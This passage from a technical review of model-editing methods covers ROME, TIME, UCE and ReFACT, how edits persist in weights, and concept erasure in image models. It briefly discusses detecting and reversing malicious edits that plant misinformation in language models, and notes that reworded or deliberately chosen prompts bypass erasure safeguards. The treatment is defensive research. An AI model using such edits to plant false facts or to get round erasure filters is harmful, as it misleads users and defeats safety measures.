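The most worrying result for practical use is that the edited models' ordinary writing was incoherent in the reproduction. Fang and colleagues had reported that Llama 3 still wrote fluently after 2,000 edits. Part of the problem was a fault in the text-generation code, which also affected the unedited models. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited models recovered but the edited ones did not. They couldn't determine whether the editing or a remaining bug was responsible.

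As of 2026, the best-supported use of these editors is still narrow. They can insert one fact, or perhaps a couple of thousand, into certain open models with up to 8 billion weights, and the edited models pass tests that compare the probabilities of two answers. It is much less certain that the edited models are still good to use.

### An edit can work without a memory

Evidence on whether a layer stores facts as key-value pairs comes from how widely the update works and from what an edited fact looks like in the weights.

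Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to Mamba, a language model without attention or MLP layers. Mamba carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Each of its blocks has three large matrices. One feeds the state, one feeds a gate that controls how much passes through, and one combines the results into the block's output.

They first traced 400 facts, replacing the subject with a different one instead of adding noise. The pattern resembled the one in GPT, with strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject and in later layers at the end of the prompt. But they found no counterpart to a transformer's MLPs, which matter strongly at the subject but not at the end.

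They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits in each of the three matrices at every layer. ROME scored well in all three over a range of early and middle layers, and the output matrix worked best overall. Edits to the gate matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers, even though tracing could have made it seem a good choice because its effects were concentrated at the subject.

This result shows that the update also works in a kind of network that Bau and colleagues did not have in mind, but it casts doubt on treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact was stored. If the model stored "the Space Needle is in Seattle" in only one of those matrices, successful edits to the other two shouldn't be taken to show that the fact was stored there too.

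As the derivation showed, the update can give a key a new output in any matrix, whether or not the layer acted as a memory. A successful edit therefore doesn't show whether the layer stored the old fact or was just a place where changing the output could change the answer.

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the similarity between Mamba and GPT comes from the task. A model that reads from left to right can't recognise a subject until its name is complete, and recognising it then is useful for whatever follows. This would explain why the last token of the name matters in both designs, but it wouldn't imply that either stores facts in a particular matrix.

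They also tested whether a simple linear formula could turn the model's representation of a subject into the answer for a given relation. The formula gave the right answer more than half the time for only 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba, and for 11 in Pythia, a transformer of similar size. The same model may well represent different kinds of facts in different ways.

### What an edit leaves in the weights

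Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that a fact inserted by ROME often stands out from the thousands of others in the matrix, which suggests that ROME doesn't write facts the same way training does. They wanted to detect and undo malicious edits, such as planted misinformation, using the edited model but not the original matrix or the edited sentence.

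Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. ROME's update is also rank-one. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of an edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces.

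Youssef and colleagues then deleted the largest pieces and checked whether the original answer came back, using 310 edits per model:

| Model | Original answer after removing 1 piece | Best result with up to 15 removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 31.9% | 62.9% |

The scores in the right-hand column are slightly optimistic because the best number of pieces was chosen using the same edits. These scores are also based only on the next token. But on a set of language tests, Llama 3 showed no further damage from the removal.

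The old answer should return, because the edited matrix is the old one plus an added piece, and subtracting exactly that piece restores the original. The more important result is that the researchers could find the added piece without knowing the original matrix. The edit is so large that it dominates the matrix, but deleting the pieces that contain it leaves most of what the model learned in training intact.

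Youssef and colleagues could also recover an edit's new answer from the edited matrix alone, by training the rest of one layer on 600 examples to output it. On new ROME edits, accuracy ranged from 91.2% for Qwen2.5 to 99.4% for GPT-2 XL, and it stayed above 87% for relations that hadn't appeared in training. Edits made with the corrected r-ROME were nearly as easy to read, so the coding error doesn't explain the trace. They attribute it mainly to how strongly an edited model favours the inserted answer.

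*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives further evidence that the old facts survive editing. Its method learns a single mask that prunes part of the edited model, and applies that mask to many different edits. On GPT-2 XL, this restored the original fact after roughly 75 to 90% of ROME edits, depending on the relation. A single mask can't store all those separate facts, so the edited models must still have contained them.

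The mask also repaired some of the general damage. ROME edits had raised the average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. (A few very bad edits can pull such an average up a long way.)

The word "editing" overstates what ROME does to a fact. The changed matrix does return a new value for the chosen key, as the formula specifies. But the old association often remains in the model, and the new one overrides it with an unusually strong signal.

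## The update in text-to-image models and newer classifiers

In 2023, researchers began using the update on text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. While a GAN turns a random vector into an image in one pass, a diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, usually over 50 steps in Stable Diffusion, with a written prompt guiding every step. A separate network, the text encoder, turns each token of the prompt into an embedding. The denoising network, called a UNet, takes in these embeddings through cross-attention layers. In each layer, one matrix turns each embedding into a key, and another turns it into a value. The layer compares the features at each location in the unfinished image with the keys to calculate how much weight each token gets there, then gives that location the weighted average of the values.

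These two matrices fit the memory view well because their inputs depend only on the prompt, not on the picture or the denoising step. The word's embedding is the memory's key, and the matrix's output is the memory's value, even when attention uses that output as a key.

### Making roses blue

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which changes a model's defaults for details the prompt doesn't specify. The user supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder mixes information from earlier words into each token, so the embedding of "roses" in the second prompt reflects the colour. TIME changes the matrices so that they produce the same output for "roses" in the first prompt as they used to produce for "roses" in the second.

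Let c be the embedding of a token in the first prompt and c* the embedding of the same token in the second. The target is v* = W c*, and TIME minimises

|W' c − v*|² + λ |W' − W|²

with the first term summed over all the tokens. This has a closed-form solution. For a single token, it simplifies to

W' = W + (v* − W c) c^T / (λ + |c|²)

As in the image and classifier edits, the new value comes from the network's own behaviour, so it doesn't have to be searched for as in ROME. But this edit drops two parts of the 2020 derivation. It replaces the exact constraint with a penalty, so the new output only approaches v*, and gets less close as λ grows. It also changes the weights along c instead of C^-1 c, because the penalty treats all directions in the weights alike. As a result, the edit doesn't avoid features that other words use.

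The researchers tested TIME on 104 edits, such as making dogs green. Each edit came with five related prompts that should also change ("a puppy") and five neighbouring ones that should not ("a cat"). The researchers used CLIP to judge which description each image matched better.

| | Unedited model | Unedited model, told the attribute | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 98.1% | 88.1% |
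| Generalisation | 12.3% | 94.7% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 90.1% | 68.3% |

An edit with TIME takes about 0.4 seconds and barely affects general image quality. Its weak point is specificity, as nearly a third of the images for neighbouring prompts matched the wrong description after an edit, compared with a tenth before. The researchers had also removed 43 edits from the test because the unedited model couldn't reliably generate the intended result even when prompted directly. This is reasonable for a method that can't teach new visual concepts, but it leaves out cases where a user would see TIME fail.

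In a test on eight other edits, raising the penalty λ from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered generalisation from 67.8% to 49.3% but raised specificity only from 65.4% to 66.5%. A likely reason is that, in the formula for a single token, λ changes the size of the edit but not its direction, so a larger λ weakens the effect on puppies along with the effect on cats. When the researchers made 82 edits at once, efficacy was still 89%, but specificity fell to 47%.

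They also used TIME on gender stereotypes. Women appeared in 4% of the images for prompts about a CEO before the edit and in 35.2% after it. But the edit for teachers overshot, lowering the share of women from 84.8% to 35.2%. The researchers had to search for a separate λ for each profession, and the values they chose ranged from 0.01 to 1,000,000.

### Listing what should stay the same

Editing one profession with TIME also shifted others. Making software developers more often female did the same to CEOs. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, therefore let the user list concepts to preserve. Their method, UCE, edits the same cross-attention matrices but minimises

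sum over edited concepts of |W' c − v*|² + sum over preserved concepts of |W' c − W c|²

The second term measures changes in the matrix's output for particular words, whereas TIME's penalty measures changes in the weights. This brings back the key statistics, now computed from a list that someone chose. Gandikota and colleagues credit the 2020 GAN work, and Bau co-wrote both that work and UCE. They describe UCE as a generalisation of both TIME and MEMIT. It reduces to TIME if the preserved "concepts" are the dimensions of the embedding, equally weighted. UCE's objective differs from MEMIT's only in where the preserved keys come from, so "generalisation" overstates the difference between those two.

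The small memory from the earlier examples shows how the methods differ. Its weights are (1, 2), and the aim is to raise its output for the key (1, 0) from 1 to 5.

| Edit | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 constraint, protecting both other keys | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| TIME with λ = 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| UCE, preserving both other keys | 3.67 | 4.33 | 0.67 |

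TIME achieves half of the intended change, with a total squared side effect of 4. UCE achieves two-thirds, with a slightly smaller side effect of about 3.6. Only the exact constraint reaches 5, but it disturbs the other keys most.

The user chooses what an edited concept should return. To erase an artist's style, UCE makes the artist's name return what "art" returns. To balance the groups shown in images of a profession, it adds a little of the embedding for each under-represented group, generates test images, and adjusts the amounts until the proportions are close to the target. It then moves the profession to the preserved list, so later edits disturb it less.

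Gandikota and colleagues measured gender balance across 35 professions with a score that is 0 for equal numbers of men and women and 1 if everyone is the same gender. The unedited model averaged 0.67, TIME 0.44 and UCE 0.22. TIME with the preservation term added scored 0.31, so preserving other concepts accounts for a good part of UCE's improvement over TIME. The edit failed for some professions. Counsellors, for example, went from nearly balanced, at 0.06, to 0.40.

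They also erased ten object classes one at a time and had a classifier label the generated images. Its accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while its accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same, at 79.8%. With an earlier method that fine-tunes the model, accuracy was 12.6% on the erased class and fell to 63.2% on the others. UCE got its results without a list of objects to preserve, so the list apparently matters less when someone erases only one distinctive thing.

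The method has a limit when edits accumulate. The researchers took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest:

| Artists erased | Match between image and caption (CLIP score, higher is better) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model stops generating ordinary scenes properly somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures. The test can't show whether this is because more artists are erased or because fewer are preserved, since each additional artist erased is one fewer preserved. Still, preserving 500 artists is not enough to protect the model from 500 erasures.

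### A rank-one edit in the text encoder

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits the text encoder instead, so the embeddings already contain the new fact when they reach the image generator. Its method is the closest to ROME. It changes the second MLP matrix of one layer with the same rank-one formula, which the paper credits to Bau and colleagues, and computes the key statistics C from Wikipedia text.

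ROME searches for the new value by making the right word likely, but this encoder doesn't predict words. ReFACT instead searches for a value that brings the encoder's summary of "The President of the United States" close to its summary of "Joe Biden" and keeps it away from its summaries of "Donald Trump" and unrelated phrases such as "a cat".

Arad and colleagues compared it with TIME on TIME's test set and on RoAD, a new set of 100 edits to roles and appearances. Each table cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity, in that order.

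| | TIME's test set | RoAD |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4.3 / 6.2 / 95.7 | 1.2 / 3.8 / 99.4 |
| TIME | 83.2 / 64.1 / 76.0 | 52.2 / 42.7 / 75.4 |
| ReFACT | 98.2 / 88.0 / 79.2 | 93.4 / 86.8 / 95.4 |

(They used a different version of CLIP as the judge, which may be why TIME's scores differ from those in its own paper.)

The comparison on RoAD is unfair to TIME, which is designed for pairs of prompts that share words and had to be adapted for pairs like "the Prince of Wales" and "Prince William". The comparison in the first column is fairer, and ReFACT's main advantage there is in generalisation. For example, an edit to "a cat" also changed kittens, and one to "apple" changed Granny Smiths. ReFACT's specificity is only about three points above TIME's, so the key statistics don't seem to have made a large difference on these edits, though the methods differ in too many other ways to be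 sure.

ReFACT takes up to two minutes per edit. Ninety edits made in a row worked almost as well as edits made separately. It does worse than TIME on faces, where adding glasses to a celebrity could change the whole face so much that the person became unrecognisable.

### Where tracing finds visual knowledge

TIME and ReFACT chose where to edit without using causal tracing. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran it on Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They added noise to a phrase such as "Van Gogh", restored one layer at every denoising step, and used CLIP to check whether the picture matched the caption again.

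In the denoising network, restoration worked in many layers, and which ones depended on the attribute. Its first self-attention layer, where parts of the image exchange information, mattered for style but not for objects, colour or action. In the text encoder, restoration worked only in the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject. In GPT, it worked at the same token but in the middle MLPs.

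They then edited the output matrix of that attention layer using the same objective as TIME. The edits removed styles and objects in under a second. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not remove the concept. So tracing predicted where this edit would work, which it had not done in Hase and colleagues' experiments on language models.

Edits can also work in places other than the one the tracing found. ReFACT edits MLPs, and layers 7 and 9 were best for most of its edits. TIME and UCE edit the cross-attention layers, most of which had little effect in the traces. One possible explanation is that an edit copied into a late attention layer replaces only that layer's contribution, while ReFACT's search can find a value strong enough to override everything before it.

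The single location also turned out to be specific to certain models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer ones:

| Model | Denoising network | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | Many layers | One state |
| SD-XL | About 5% of layers | No single state |
| DeepFloyd | No strong effect anywhere | No single state |

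They suggest that the single state appears only in models that use one CLIP text encoder by itself. DeepFloyd uses a different type of encoder, and SD-XL combines two.

They therefore tried another intervention, in which a few neighbouring cross-attention layers receive a different prompt from the rest. Suppose most layers receive "in the style of Van Gogh" and a few receive only "in the style of painting". If the Van Gogh style disappears from the image, those few layers control it. Two layers were enough to control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three out of 70 were enough in SD-XL. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt. For example, different layers controlled what the British monarch and the US president looked like.

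So knowledge in the same denoising network can look spread out or concentrated depending on the intervention. Restoring a layer tests whether it can repair a damaged picture, while changing the prompt that the layer receives tests whether it can alter an undamaged one.

### Whether erased concepts stay erased

The UCE results on objects are for prompts that name the erased concept. This is the easiest case, because the edit changed the output for that name. Later work found that erasure is much less reliable with other wording. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a model with "Van Gogh style" erased still produced the style when prompted for a painting of a starry night. That test used a different erasure method, but *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes the problem as general. Text-based erasure remains tied to the prompts used for it, and related prompts with different wording can bring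 the concept back.

The same thing happened with ROME when rewording a moral judgement gave it a different key. The gap matters more here because people erase concepts for reasons such as copyright and safety, and some users will try to get around the edit. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) notes that erasure works well against explicit mentions, but deliberately chosen inputs can bypass most methods.

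*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested UCE and a fine-tuning method. It found that erased objects could return in high visual quality with little effort, and concluded that such edits often affect only surface behaviour. This makes sense for UCE, which changes how the network processes words but not the layers that generate the object.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that existing erasure methods also damage overall image quality and concepts they were not meant to remove.

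Closed-form edits are still used, however. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups ReFACT and UCE with several successors, one of which makes over 1,000 changes at once. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline for newer generators because it needs no retraining and doesn't depend on a particular architecture.

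### Editing vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Every patch can exchange information with every other, unlike the tokens in GPT. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to choose which weights to change when editing these models.

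To train the second network, the researchers paste a small piece of an unrelated picture onto a photograph, which usually shifts the classifier's prediction. The network picks a small set of weights, which are then fine-tuned for a few steps to restore the original prediction. Over many such examples, it learns which weights to change. To make a real edit, the user supplies one misclassified photograph and its correct label, and the program fine-tunes only the weights the network picks.

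To narrow down which layers to edit, the researchers first fine-tuned different groups of three neighbouring layers on 100 photographs of volleyball that the model had labelled basketball. Changing the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 of 12 best balanced fixing similar errors with preserving predictions on other images. Changing attention layers did more harm to those other predictions. This result agrees with the 2021 finding that classifier edits work better in later layers, but it comes from tests on a single kind of mistake.

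Yang and colleagues object to the 2021 method because the user has to know what the unfamiliar concept is, where it is in the picture, and what it should count as. Their own method needs only a label, but training on a label also caused the broader fine-tuning's one error in the 2021 "iPod" test. Yang and colleagues report the best trade-off between generalisation and specificity on their own benchmark. Neither that result nor the method's convenience shows that it would correct more snowy scooters than the 2021 edit did.

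In other recent work, Kim and Do edit a whole class at once, using the direction in which the class's features moved when the classifier learned it. Reversing that direction can undo what the model learned about the class. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on the 2021 edit and applies the 2020 rank-one update, including its statistics of the keys, to correct unreliable classifiers.

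A comparison in *SALVE* (2025) looks more direct than it is. It includes a baseline inspired by ROME, which suppresses one class by changing the last layer of a ResNet-18:

change = (v* − W k) k^T / |k|²

This formula has no C. The 2020 derivation improves on this edit along k*, so we can't infer from the baseline's performance how well the 2021 method would do.

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) has language models edit a vision network's weights and tests whether training can prepare the network for later editing. The paper's score combines an edit's success with its side effects. With each of two language models as the editor, the best preparation method raised this score by an average of 0.12 over ordinary training. How easy a classifier is to edit therefore depends partly on how it was trained, which the 2021 experiments did not vary.

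### Stopping CLIP from reading

The 2021 edit corrected the classification of all six photographs with an "iPod" note by changing what the network retrieved for one word. Most later defences against typographic attacks aim to suppress the influence of any writing in an image, and several do this by switching off parts of the network, as in the early GAN experiments.

*Dyslexify* (2025) began by locating the layers where CLIP recognises written words. It trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to predict the word written on an image. In models of every size, information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added this information, while MLPs tended to remove or obscure it. The defence therefore switches off the attention heads that contribute most to it and, unlike ROME, does not change the MLP weights.

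*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) intervenes on finer features. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that splits a layer's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. The researchers found features that respond to added text and suppressed them. They compared the result with an earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, on three sets of attacked images:

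| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Suppressed features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The gains are large on one benchmark and modest on the other two. The table doesn't include the 2021 edit, and the images and versions of CLIP differ, so these scores can't be compared directly with that edit's six out of six.

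Suppressing a model's response to all writing should make it worse at reading street signs and labels, a problem that an edit to one word mostly avoids. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) switches off attention heads that respond to the look of writing. These heads react to scrambled letters much as they do to real words, so changing the wording of an attack shouldn't make it more effective. The researchers left measuring the loss in reading ability for future work. They also didn't test handwriting, which appeared on the notes in the 2021 photographs.
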